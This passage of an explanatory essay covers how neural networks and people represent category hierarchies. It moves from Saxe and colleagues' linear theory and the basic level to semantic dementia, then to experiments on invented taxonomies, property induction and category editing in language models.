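Rosch and Mervis's typicality score weights each property by the number of category members that have it, so someone has to decide beforehand what the members are. Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality as its position $v_i$ on the relevant mode. This is also a weighted sum of its properties, but the weights come from the whole table:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_m u_m\, M_{mi} .$$

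On the animal–plant mode, moving has a weight of 0.58 and having roots −0.58. Flying and swimming each have 0.29, bark and petals each have −0.29, and growing has 0. A canary moves and flies, so its score is (0.58 + 0.29)/1.73 = 0.5. With the same weights, a snail that moves but neither flies nor swims would score 0.33, making it a less typical animal than the canary.

This definition measures contrast between categories. On a mode that separates birds from fish, penguins would score lower for swimming as well as for not flying, whereas Rosch and Mervis's score does not depend on the properties of fish. The definition also suggests looking for typicality in a language model by ranking birds along the direction that separates them from fish, rather than by their closeness to the word "bird". In the linear network, items further along a mode produce stronger outputs from it, so any measure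 of performance that increases with the output will be higher for typical items.

Coherence concerns whether a set of things forms a natural category at all. "Red things that cannot swim" is perfectly well defined, but nobody needs a word for it. Older definitions of coherence were circular, because identifying the members required knowing which properties mattered, and the reverse. Saxe and colleagues considered $K_o$ items that tend to have the same $K_f$ properties, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties in total. Each of these properties occurs in a member with probability *p*, while the background probability is *q*. They define coherence as

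$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} ,$$

and show that the network doesn't learn the category at all unless *C* is above 1.

In a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, setting *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1 makes the first fraction equal to 1. A category of 40 items with 40 characteristic properties then has a coherence of about 1.26, and the network can learn it even though each of those properties is missing from most members. With 30 items and 30 properties, the coherence is 0.71, and the network can't distinguish the category from noise. The network finds the members and their properties at the same time, so it doesn't need to know either in advance.

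For nested categories, Saxe and colleagues measure a category's coherence by its singular value. In their evolutionary data, the broadest categories are always the most coherent. This doesn't match people's preference for naming things at a middle level, such as "bird". A middle level can have the largest singular value if the categories at that level are strongly dissimilar.

### From one new fact to others

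The theory also covers property induction. Suppose the network learns that canaries have some new property *x*, and only the weights from the hidden layer to *x* change. The output for *x* when the input is another item *j* is then

$$\hat{y}_x(j) = \frac{h_j \cdot h_{\text{canary}}}{\lVert h_{\text{canary}} \rVert^2} ,$$

which depends on how far the two hidden patterns overlap. How widely the property spreads depends on when the network learns about it:

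| Property *x*, learned of canaries | 1τ | 2τ | 3τ | Training complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmon | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| oak, rose | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Young children also extend new properties to distantly related things, and become more selective as they grow older.

A new item with one known property works similarly. The network adjusts the new item's hidden pattern just far enough to produce that property, and the pattern brings other properties with it. The example that Saxe and colleagues use is a "blick". The figures are for the fully trained network above:

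| Property | After learning that a blick moves | After learning that a blick flies |
|---|---|---|
| grows | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| moves | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| flies | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| swims | 0.50 | −0.35 |
| has roots | −0.21 | −0.13 |

Most of these outputs are sensible. If a blick moves, it probably grows and doesn't have roots, and there is an even chance that it flies. But everything in the table grows, and everything that flies also moves, so the table implies that a flying blick both moves and grows. The network's outputs for these two properties are well below 1 because one property moves the hidden pattern only part of the way. Rumelhart's sparrow was an easier case because its training fixed three names at once.

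In both examples the new fact is about an item. Inheritance in the strict sense starts from a category, as when someone learns that all birds have *x*, and neither network has an input unit for bird. Murphy and colleagues describe a way around a similar problem, adapted from the procedure for new items. One can start from the output unit for a name, such as "bird", work backwards to the hidden pattern that best fits it, and then run that pattern forwards through the network.

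If a linear network attaches *x* to the pattern found in this way with the smallest possible change in weights, the weights for *x* must be identical to those for the name "bird". Every item therefore activates *x* exactly as strongly as it activates "bird". Inheritance is all-or-none if the activation of category names is all-or-none, and graded if the network activates them more for robins than for penguins. Murphy and colleagues expect name activation to be graded in Rogers and McClelland's network. That would produce Sloman's pattern, but it wouldn't explain why people who agree that penguins are birds still hesitate to extend *x* to them.

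### Exceptions, rules and sentences about categories

Pines are plants without ordinary leaves, so a stored hierarchy needs an exception for them. The theorist also has to decide which properties are general enough to store at the plant level. Rogers and McClelland's network requires no such decision. Early in training it attributes leaves to pines, because most of the other plants have them, and later it learns that pines lack them. The exception is a weak regularity that takes longer to learn, but it is fragile. When Rogers and McClelland added noise to the trained network's internal patterns, the network attributed leaves to pines again, much as patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of concepts, may draw a swan with four legs.

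The muffelet is a harder case, because people can use a single sentence about it immediately, while these networks learn through small changes over many passes. Raising the learning rate to teach the network a new fact quickly can wreck older knowledge, an effect called catastrophic interference. Rumelhart avoided this by freezing every weight except those from the sparrow unit, but this doesn't explain how a brain would select which connections to freeze. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that people have a second, fast-learning memory system in the medial temporal lobes that holds the new fact at first and helps the slow system learn it gradually.

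That is a reasonable answer for a single fact about muffelets. It explains explicit reasoning less well, because people can chain rules they have only just memorised, as Murphy and colleagues' students did with pairs of nonsense names. The reversed distance effect in the bug experiment fits the network better. The most distant pairs always included one of the broadest categories, and Murphy and colleagues note that Rogers and McClelland's model could answer questions about those categories fastest.

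Statements about two categories raise a related problem. To judge "a robin is a fish", Quillian's program compares two nodes, but in Rumelhart's network "fish" is only an output. One solution is to use Murphy and colleagues' backward step to find the hidden pattern that goes with the name "robin", then run it forwards and see whether "fish" becomes active. Its activation should stay low, so the network can reject the statement. This answers the objection that such a network can't represent the question. But the answer depends on a prototypical robin rather than on every robin, so the network can't distinguish "all robins are birds" from "robins are typically birds".

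Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that linear networks leave out a great deal, including computations that depend on context. Rumelhart's relation inputs require such computations. In a linear network, changing the relation from CAN to HAS would change the outputs by the same amount for every item, so it could not bring up wings for a canary and roots for an oak. The simplified network therefore leaves relations out. The original network is nonlinear, but its internal patterns separate in much the same order, so the linear theory does seem to capture the cause of that order. The theory is much less informative about a nonlinear network's outputs, because a nonlinear output could move the 0.65 for a flying blick's movement close to 1.

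The hand-written inputs are another simplification. Children see animals before anyone lists their properties, and a canary looks more like a robin than like an oak from the start. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Jain, Lake and Gureckis respond to a known limitation of the model's features by extending the model to raw pixels.

### Predictions for large networks

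If large networks organise concepts in this way, related concepts should overlap by degrees, and damage to a general concept should have different effects from those that the stored hierarchy predicts. Deleting the animal–plant mode from the trained network above gives the following:

| Output | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| canary grows | 1 | 1 |
| canary moves | 1 | 0.5 |
| oak moves | 0 | 0.5 |
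| canary flies | 1 | 0.75 |
| salmon flies | 0 | −0.25 |

In Collins and Quillian's model, removing the animal node would leave "a canary flies" intact and have no effect on oaks. In the small network, the general property becomes uncertain for animals and spreads to plants, while the specific knowledge weakens but doesn't disappear. An experimenter who edits a category in a language model should therefore check unrelated categories as well as members of the edited one.

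Broad distinctions should appear earlier in training and account for more of the differences between concepts afterwards. Testing the order of learning requires copies of the model saved during training, so a finished model can be tested only for the second effect. The size of that effect also depends on which layer is measured. In the network above, the squared contribution of the animal–plant mode is three times that of the canary–salmon mode in the outputs, but only 1.7 times in the hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues show that this holds in general for networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights, because a mode's weight in the outputs is then the square of its weight in the hidden layer. A language model learns from text rather than a table of properties, so the prediction also requires broad distinctions to be stronger than fine ones in patterns of word use.

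The theory leaves the individual hidden units undetermined. If the hidden patterns are rotated and the output weights rotated back to match, every answer stays the same. Suppose that one hidden unit carries the animal–plant mode and another the canary–salmon mode. Turning these two axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, A and B:

| | Animal–plant unit | Canary–salmon unit | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
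| canary | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| salmon | 0.66 | −0.71 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| oak, rose | −0.66 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

A researcher who examined units A and B would find one for canaries, one for salmon and none for animals, although this network gives exactly the same answers as the other one. The sum of A and B still separates animals from plants, so the general concept exists as a direction. Rotation also preserves the distances between patterns. Two networks that start from different small random weights therefore end up with different units but nearly the same similarities between items. Networks that start from large weights can differ in both their units and their similarities.

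A nonlinear function applied to each unit separately removes some of this freedom, because it acts differently along the units' own axes than along other directions. Individual units in a large network may therefore be meaningful, but the linear theory gives no reason to expect one of them to represent "bird".

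## Which level is learned, named and lost first

The small network learns broad distinctions first, and "bird" has no special status as the level between "animal" and "canary". But people shown a picture of a beagle usually call it a dog, although "animal" and "beagle" are equally correct.

### The basic level

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this preferred middle level the basic level. They had 200 students list the properties of things at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Twenty students saw each name, and a property counted if at least six of them listed it. The last two columns are averages over several categories.

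| Broad category | Properties of the broad category | One level down | Two levels down |
|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | 3 | 9.0 (chair, table, lamp) | 10.3 |
| clothing | 3 | 10.0 (pants, socks, shirt) | 12.0 |
| vehicle | 4 | 8.7 (car, bus, truck) | 11.2 |
| bird | 11 | 14.7 (cardinal, eagle, sparrow) | 15.3 |

Students listed many more properties for "chair" than for "furniture", but only about one more for "kitchen chair" than for "chair". Rosch and colleagues had expected birds to follow the same pattern, with sparrow and eagle at the basic level, but the students already listed 11 properties for "bird". The researchers have no count for "animal", which they left out because English speakers often use the word to mean "mammal".

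In a separate experiment, students wrote down names for pictures. They gave basic names 530 to 533 times out of about 540 in each of three conditions, including one where only a more specific name would have told the pictures apart. They knew the broader names, which were often more common words in English. Students were also fastest to confirm basic names, taking 535 milliseconds on average, compared with 591 for broader names and 659 for more specific ones.

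Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level with cue validity, which measures how well a property predicts a category. The cue validity of a whole category *c* is the sum

$$V(c) = \sum_{p \in A(c)} P(c \mid p) ,$$

where $A(c)$ is the set of properties common to its members and $P(c \mid p)$ is the probability that something with property *p* belongs to *c*. Imagine a world where all animals breathe and move, all birds also have feathers, wings and a beak, and robins also have a red breast. Only animals breathe or move, a third of them are birds, and a tenth of the birds are robins. If no other animals share the birds' or robins' special properties, the totals are:

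- animal: 1 + 1 = 2
- bird: 3 × 1 + 2 × ⅓ ≈ 3.67
- robin: 1 + 3 × 1/10 + 2 × 1/30 ≈ 1.37

Birds score highest because they have several properties in common that other animals lack. The result depends on counting only common properties. If every property counted for every category, "animal" could never score below "bird", since every bird is an animal.

Rosch and colleagues speculated that people first recognise the basic category and then infer the broader one. If so, people would use an is-a link every time they recognised a dog as an animal.

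### Broad distinctions in infancy

At first glance, children also seem to start with the basic level. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The children were right 99% of the time when the pair belonged to the same basic category, such as two cats, but only 55% of the time when the pair shared only a broader category, such as a cat and a fish, which are both animals.

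However, the third picture always came from the other domain, so the two cats might appear with a car. A child could choose the cats without being able to tell cats from dogs. The experiment shows that young children see members of a basic category as alike, but it doesn't show that they learn narrow distinctions before broad ones.

When researchers test the ability to distinguish categories, the order usually reverses. *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy* reviews experiments that record the order in which infants touch toys. At 18 months, infants distinguished animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses. By 30 months, they could also distinguish dogs from horses. The linear theory derives the same coarse-to-fine order for networks with two layers of weights.

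A 2026 brain-imaging study, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, complicates this. At two months, activity in the infants' visual cortex already distinguished basic categories and reflected the division between animate and inanimate things. The correlation with that division rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The broad division therefore becomes clearer with age, but it doesn't appear in the brain before the basic categories. Infants may see differences long before they use them to sort things.

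### What semantic dementia leaves behind

Semantic dementia gradually destroys tissue towards the front of the temporal lobes. Patients lose their knowledge of concepts, while their grammar, visual perception and memory for daily events remain largely intact. In *The Selective Impairment of Semantic Memory*, Warrington (1975) studied three patients who could no longer identify common objects and found that specific knowledge was more vulnerable than general knowledge, for both pictures and words.

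Hodges, Graham and Patterson (1995), in *Charting the progression in semantic dementia*, followed a patient called JL for two years. At first JL could name nearly as many animals as healthy people, but almost no breeds of dog. At one stage JL called every four-legged animal a cat, a dog or a horse. The broadest distinction, between living and man-made things, eventually broke down too. None of JL's wrong-category names in the first session confused a living thing with a man-made one, but by the fourth session almost half did.

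*Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory* (Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2004) examined how errors change as the disease advances, using 57 sessions in which 15 patients named 48 drawings. Patients with more severe damage more often gave no name. There was a smaller increase in names that were correct but too general, such as "animal" for a dog. Wrong names from the same domain, such as "dog" for a goat, first became more common with severity and then less common. Names from the wrong domain were rare.

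Collins and Quillian's hierarchy predicts that general knowledge is lost before specific knowledge, which is the reverse of the order seen in patients. Suppose that damage leaves each link and each stored property intact with a probability of 0.8. The chance of still knowing that canaries sing is then 0.8. The chance is 0.64 for knowing that they fly, which also requires the link to bird, and 0.51 for knowing that they have skin, which requires two links. A search that started from the top of the tree would produce the order seen in patients, but it would not explain why healthy people confirm "dog" faster than "animal".

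Fruit creates a problem for both versions. Patients usually sort pictures into living and man-made things more accurately than into narrower groups, although part of this advantage may come from guessing, which succeeds half the time with two groups and a third of the time with three. But Rogers and colleagues found that the most severely affected patients were at or below chance when sorting pictures of fruit as living or man-made, yet made no errors when separating fruit and vegetables from land animals and air creatures. A top-down search can't reach "fruit" without passing through "living thing". However, it is odd to ask whether a picked apple is living or man-made, which may exaggerate the effect.

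Rogers and colleagues had predicted this from a neural network. The network has one group of units for what things look like and another for names and other verbal descriptions, joined by a layer of semantic units. They trained it to produce a thing's description from its picture and its picture from its description, then removed random connections. With 10–35% of the connections gone, its naming errors resembled those of the patients. The network had learned to represent fruit as more similar to man-made objects than to animals, because fruit and simple objects look alike. Damage therefore made it more likely to classify fruit as man-made.

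### One set of patterns, several orders

Rogers and McClelland (2007), in the précis of their book *Semantic Cognition*, apply a single theory to infancy, the basic level, expertise and dementia. In this theory, the order in which levels are learned, named and lost depends on how the patterns for different things are spaced and on the tasks the network must use them for.

In an invented example where patterns are points on a line, canaries lie between 0 and 1, robins between 2 and 3, dogs between 12 and 13, and tools from 33 upwards. A thing keeps a name as long as its pattern is closer to the patterns of other things with that name than to the patterns of things without it.

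| Name | Spread of its members | Gap to the nearest non-member | Gap divided by spread | How far a canary at 1 can drift before losing the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| bird | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6.5 |
| animal | 13 | 20 | 1.5 | 22 |

A name is easiest to learn when the patterns it covers are close together, so that practice with one helps with the rest, and far from all others, so that the network doesn't have to suppress the name for near neighbours. The fourth column roughly measures this, and "bird" scores highest. Damage makes patterns drift, so the last column matters more then, and "animal" is safest by that measure. A damaged canary pattern stays among the animals long after it has left the canaries, so the network can still attribute to it properties that most animals share, such as breathing.

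The theory also predicts that people who have to answer very quickly will do better with "animal" than with "bird", even though they do better with "bird" when they have enough time. When someone sees a canary, its pattern takes time to form. If the pattern starts near 30 and moves towards 1, it enters the region for animals before the one for birds. Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, confirmed this prediction in healthy people. They also found that patients with impaired conceptual knowledge categorised things more accurately at the general level than at the basic one.

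These results count against Rosch and colleagues' suggestion that people infer the general category from the basic one. A patient who can tell that something is an animal, but not that it is a dog, can't be relying on an is-a link from dog to animal. The patient may still know or infer other properties through such links.

Close and Pothos (2012) offer a competing explanation of the same reversals in terms of simplicity, so the reversals don't establish that people use distributed patterns. Different kinds of brain damage can also have different effects. Crutch and Warrington (2008), in *Contrasting patterns of comprehension for superordinate, basic-level, and subordinate names*, found that patients with semantic dementia and patients with language problems after a stroke differed in which levels of name they understood.

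Word frequency may also matter, because patients with semantic dementia are much better at naming familiar things and the simulation didn't vary familiarity. Rogers and colleagues also chose which items had general names in training, and built the properties by hand to match patterns in people's lists and drawings. The match with patients therefore shows that this kind of similarity can produce the errors, but not that it does so alone in the brain.

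### Experts use more specific names

If the basic level depends on spacing, learning to tell similar things apart should move it. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) tested dog experts and birdwatchers with at least ten years' experience. In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new properties for specific kinds, such as robin or beagle, as for bird or dog, but outside it they listed far fewer for the specific kinds.

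The experts also used specific names more often in their own field, for 57% of pictures compared with 21% in the other group's. Birdwatchers used them for 74% of birds, but dog experts for only 40% of dogs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that birdwatching consists largely of identifying species, whereas dog experts often train or breed one or two breeds. Naming therefore seems to depend on how people use their knowledge as well as how much they have.

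Atypical members of a category can have the same effect even on people without expertise. Penguins look so unlike other birds that people confirm "penguin" faster than "bird", as Murphy and Brownell found in 1985. The basic level can therefore differ between members of the same category, so it can't be described as a single level across the whole tree.

### Which names do models prefer?

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models that take images and text as input also prefer basic names. They showed 28,250 images, 50 from each of 565 categories, to Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) and Molmo 7B-D. They asked the models to describe the main subject in as few words as possible, and counted an answer as basic if it contained the category's name.

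Llama used the basic name for 60% of images and Molmo for 52%, and both used it slightly more often for living things. When the prompt told them to name the relevant kind of expert and answer as one, the figures fell to 54% for Llama and 49% for Molmo. The paper's test statistics are too large for these counts (77 for Llama, where the counts give about 14), but the drops are still much too large to be due to chance.

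These percentages are hard to compare with the 98–99% that Rosch and colleagues found in people. An answer without the expected word might be more specific, more general, a synonym or wrong. A specific phrase such as "passenger plane" can count as basic because it contains the basic word. With the expert prompt, the models also used part of their 30-token limit to introduce themselves, which left less room for the description. Sawyer and colleagues didn't count specific names separately, so the drop doesn't show that the models switched to them.

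Even if a prompt clearly switched a model to naming species, the cause would differ from the one in birdwatchers, who name species because years of practice have taught them the differences. The prompt can make the model imitate how experts write without teaching it anything about birds. Likewise, a model might output "dog" most often simply because people usually write it in captions.

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) studied the level below by asking 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as kinds of dog. They gave the same task to eight language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them. Only 24% of the best model's top five answers matched people's.

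Some answers weren't real kinds. After "Douglas fir", the largest model gave "white Scotch fir" and "red California fir". It had learned how fir names usually look but not which firs exist. But it also listed 26 real kinds of orchid where people listed 5, so low agreement with people doesn't always mean that a model has learned less.

Pedrotti and colleagues then reversed the task. They gave each model a list of up to ten kinds, such as breeds of dog, and checked which category name made "… are types of ___" most probable. The models chose the right basic category out of 187 in 84–98% of cases, but the right broad category out of 12 in only 38–64%, even though random guessing would be right far more often with 12 options than with 187.

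This looks like a strong basic-level advantage, but the names often contain the answer. "Christmas fir", for example, contains "fir" but not "plant". People also seldom write that firs and spruces "are types of plant", so a model may assign the sentence a low probability even if it has learned that the sentence is true. The test measures which category name fits the sentence best, and a model that fails it might still attribute the properties of plants to firs.

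### What would a damaged model forget first?

Neither study damaged its models, so the results don't show whether a damaged language model would lose the fact that canaries are yellow before the fact that they breathe. Rogers and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. A researcher could delete random connections in increasing numbers, repeat this with different random choices, and test the model on properties at each level. Questions at every level should be equally easy to guess correctly, and the facts should be about equally common in the training text. Otherwise, the damaged model might do better on general properties only because they are easier to guess or appeared more often in training. Pruning would imitate the disease less well because it usually removes the connections that seem to matter least.

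Whales could serve the same purpose as fruit. They look and live more like fish than like most mammals, so if knowledge depends on similarity, a damaged model should start to output "has gills" for whales while still outputting "lives in the sea". In a strict stored hierarchy, losing the link from whale to mammal wouldn't cause that error.

If a researcher asks a language model to label a latent that is active for robins, canaries and penguins, the model may answer "bird" partly because people usually use that word, even if the latent is also active for bats and other flying things. Resistance to damage is no better a guide, since it would favour "animal" over "bird" whenever a representation could drift further without leaving the broader category. The best-represented level can also differ between brain areas. Iordan, Greene and colleagues (2015) found that early visual cortex in people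 represents objects best at the specific level, and that this advantage over the basic level shrinks in later areas. In a sparse autoencoder, the best-represented level also depends on the size of the dictionary.

The label "bird" would have better support if removing the latent changed the model's answers about robins and penguins but not about bats or dogs.

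## Invented taxonomies and edited categories in language models

Nonsense properties such as "daxable" only partly solve the problem of testing inheritance with real animals. The property is new to a language model, but robins and birds already appear in its training text, and nobody knows how often that text includes the fact that robins are birds.

Psychologists can invent a property, but they have to use categories that people already know, and they can't measure people's lifetime exposure to those categories. A researcher studying a language model can invent both the categories and their properties, and so control every fact that connects them.

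### From robins to sparrows

Much of the research on new properties concerns property induction between siblings, which are concepts with the same parent, such as robin and sparrow. People who are told that robins have an unfamiliar property think sparrows are more likely to have it than geese are. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues explained such judgements in *Category-based induction* (1990) by combining similarity with coverage, which is how well the examples represent the smallest category that contains all the concepts mentioned. If flies have a property, bees probably do too. People are often less sure about bees when told that both flies and orangutans have the property, because the smallest category is then animals instead of insects.

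Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, asked 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose the stronger of two arguments. GPT-4 agreed with people about similarity and typicality, but it treated an added premise about orangutans as extra support for a conclusion about bees. GPT-3.5 did poorly on most of the tests.

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, trained three models similar to BERT to judge sentences about properties as true or false. They then adjusted the weights until each model accepted a new sentence, such as "a robin can dax". The models extended the new property more strongly to other birds than to non-birds. They also favoured an animal's own category for six animals, including dolphins and whales, that share more listed properties with another category than with their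 own. This is evidence that the models were not simply comparing listed properties, although they may have read many times that dolphins are mammals.

### Eight invented entities

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight entities. They used Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers have released copies saved during training. They continued training from one of these copies on the original text, mixed with sentences about the entities. These sentences made up about 2–4% of the text for 5,000 training steps. Each gave one entity one property, as in "bisder chubbles bragely", and none named a category.

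The categories existed only in the pattern of shared properties. If the entities are labelled A to H, all eight had two properties in common. A to D shared two more, as did E to H, and each pair of siblings (A and B, C and D, and so on) shared another two. This forms a binary tree with three levels of category:

| Compared with entity B | Smallest category that contains both | Shared properties |
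|---|---|---|
| A | a pair | 6 |
| C, D | a group of four | 4 |
| E, F, G, H | all eight | 2 |

Entity A also had a probe property that no other entity had, and C to H each had its own control property. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether a model would extend A's property to B more readily than the control properties. The probe and control properties shared a verb and differed only in the adverb, so they compared the probabilities of the adverbs. They averaged over 12 sentence frames, ten of which had not appeared in training.

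Their measure is the induction advantage:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\Big(\log p(P \mid f(E)) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{C_i \in C}\log p(C_i \mid f(E))\Big).$$

Here *E* is the target entity (B), *P* is the probe property, *C* is the set of six control properties, and *f*(*E*) is a sentence frame containing the target's name. Suppose that in one frame the model assigns a probability of 0.08 to the probe property, 0.01 to each of three control properties, and 0.04 to each of the other three. The average of the six controls' log probabilities is ln 0.02, so the advantage is ln 0.08 − ln 0.02 = ln 4, or about 1.39. The model therefore assigns the sibling's property four times the probability of a typical property of a more distant entity. An advantage of zero would mean that the two probabilities were equal.

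In Pythia with 160 million parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion, the advantage became clearly positive during training. The models gave A's property a higher probability for A than for B, and for B they gave it a higher probability than the control properties. When Sobotka and colleagues left the shared properties out of the training text, the difference between the probe and control properties disappeared, so the names and sentence frames can't explain it.

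The measure averages over all six control properties, so it doesn't show whether B is more likely to receive a property from C, which shares four properties with it, than from E, which shares two. The activations do show this gradient in a middle layer of each model, where the deeper the category two entities shared, the more similar their activations were.

Sobotka and colleagues also tried to recover the whole tree from these activations. Their clustering method joins the eight entities into four pairs, the pairs into two groups of four, and those into one group, minimizing the total distance between the items it joins at each step. The result matched the real tree perfectly for OLMo 2 and almost perfectly for Pythia, but did not match it before training. The method always produces a balanced binary tree, so the finding is the arrangement of the entities within it, one of 315 possible.

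The linear theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts this geometric hierarchy, which appears here in much larger, nonlinear networks that learned from sentences. The finding favours the distributed view over any account in which the learner must be given the is-a links. A model that compared separate lists of properties could produce the same answers, but its activations for siblings would not need to be similar. Nobody has yet shown that the similarity causes the induction. A researcher could test this by moving B's activations towards those of C and checking whether the model then attributes C's property to B.

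### More training helps and more parameters don't

The models learned to extend properties between siblings better if they had first been trained on more ordinary text. Sobotka and colleagues started from copies saved at different points in that training, from untrained to fully trained, and gave each the same sentences about the invented entities. Later copies showed a larger induction advantage, with a few exceptions. None of the earlier text was about these entities, so the models must have learned something more general, perhaps that things with many properties in common tend to share others.

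Increasing the number of parameters had the opposite effect. With the same amount of training text, the advantage declined from the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to the largest tested (2.8 billion), and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large model can quickly memorise each fact separately, whereas a small one has to save space by representing what the entities share. In support, they found that the larger Pythia models memorised the facts faster and had a smaller advantage during the first 1,000 steps. Their explanation is close to Quillian's argument for cognitive economy, except that the saving comes from overlapping patterns.

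Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, so the models differed in learning rate as well as size. A larger model might also learn sooner to tell siblings apart, as Saxe and colleagues' small network eventually does with the canary and the salmon. Comparing models once they have memorised the facts equally well, rather than after the same number of steps, would help separate these explanations.

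It also isn't obvious that extending A's property to B is correct. The training text states B's other properties thousands of times but never this one. A person who had heard thousands of times that robins have some property, but never that sparrows do, might reasonably conclude that sparrows lack it. The larger models may fit the evidence better.

The decline also depends on holding the amount of training text fixed, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. Results from models of up to 7 billion parameters do not show that today's largest models are worse at induction.

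### Changing the taxonomy

When the sentences about the entities stopped, the models lost both the facts and the advantage within a few hundred training steps. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one taxonomy and then on another that regrouped the same entities and gave them new shared properties. Even though sentences about the entities continued, the models gradually lost the old grouping, and they learned the new one less well than models that started with it.

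In a stored hierarchy, redirecting a link from one parent to another should be no harder than creating it. If categories are overlapping patterns, interference is more likely because the entities start out close to their former siblings. However, the comparison models had no earlier training on invented entities. Training them first on a taxonomy of unrelated entities would show whether the conflict between the old and new parents causes the difficulty.

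A prompt can change the grouping without further training. In one experiment, two models with about a billion parameters learned only the shared properties. When a prompt then gave entity A a new property, they extended it to A's sibling more than they extended the properties of distant entities. In another, the prompt listed properties that implied a different grouping from the one in training, and with enough repetitions the models followed the prompt. Language models can therefore use a new fact without changing their weights, which the small networks of Rumelhart and of Saxe and colleagues could not do.

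Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that their tree is small and balanced and has no exceptions comparable to flightless birds. They had to include the facts in every batch of training text because models often failed to memorise them when the facts appeared less often. The experiments test transfer only between siblings. The categories had no names, so the researchers could not tell a model that a whole category had a property and then ask about its members.

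### From an invented parent to its children

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested inheritance from parent to child categories. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, along with their properties, and replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". A model that learns that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should infer that gruds are rony.

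The researchers taught these facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways, by training it further on 2,200 short articles (fine-tuning) and by putting a sample of the articles in the prompt. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to several answers. The wrong answers were true of something else in the articles, so the model couldn't choose by recognising familiar words. It made these inferences much better from the prompt than from fine-tuning.

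In the hardest test, as with the muffelet, the unfamiliar kind of dog, the articles stated only which parent a category belonged to. Models still struggled to infer the properties of these categories after fine-tuning, and the prompt helped very little. For the other categories, the articles gave further facts, so a model could guess that gruds are rony from what gruds shared with other abmes. Models therefore did poorly specifically when an is-a link was the only useful information. This favours the distributed view, and it is a serious failure if a language model is supposed to inherit properties as people do.

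The failure with the prompt is less certain than the failure with fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues shortened the prompt by using only one in eight of the articles, which may sometimes have left out a fact the model needed. Their scoring also did not let the model reason in steps before answering, and much more capable models have appeared since.

Fine-tuning worked better when Lampinen and colleagues first had a model write out inferences from the articles and added these to the training text. The results were often better than with the prompt. This method gives up cognitive economy, because the model is trained on the inherited property separately for each child.

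### If a cobra were a dog

Another way to find out whether properties depend on category membership is to change the membership and see what follows. Researchers who edit language models try to replace one fact without retraining the whole model. If an edit turns cobras into dogs, the three human accounts make different predictions:

- In a stored hierarchy, the edit redirects the link from cobra, so cobras should immediately bark and stop having the properties of snakes, except for any stored with cobra itself.
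- On the comparison view, a model works out the category from the properties. Forcing it to answer "dog" should leave the properties as they were.
- On the distributed view, the result depends on what the edit changes. If it moves the pattern for cobra towards the patterns for dogs, the properties should follow, as they did for Rumelhart's sparrow. If it changes only the connection to the word "dog", they shouldn't.

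*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) made 976 such changes to Llama 2 7B, covering animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments. It compared three methods: fine-tuning, ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to one of the model's weight matrices, and leaving the weights alone but starting the prompt with a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog". Nineteen people answered the same kind of multiple-choice question after a similar instruction. The table gives the proportion of correct answers. Guessing would score roughly 0.25 on the property questions.

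| | Before editing | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Properties that should stay the same | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

After fine-tuning, the model almost always gave the new category, but it gave that category's properties no more often than chance. ROME changed the category less reliably but did better on properties. If the model answered as before when a ROME edit failed, it gave the new category's properties after about half of the successful edits, since (0.43 − 0.22 × 0.14)/0.78 ≈ 0.51.

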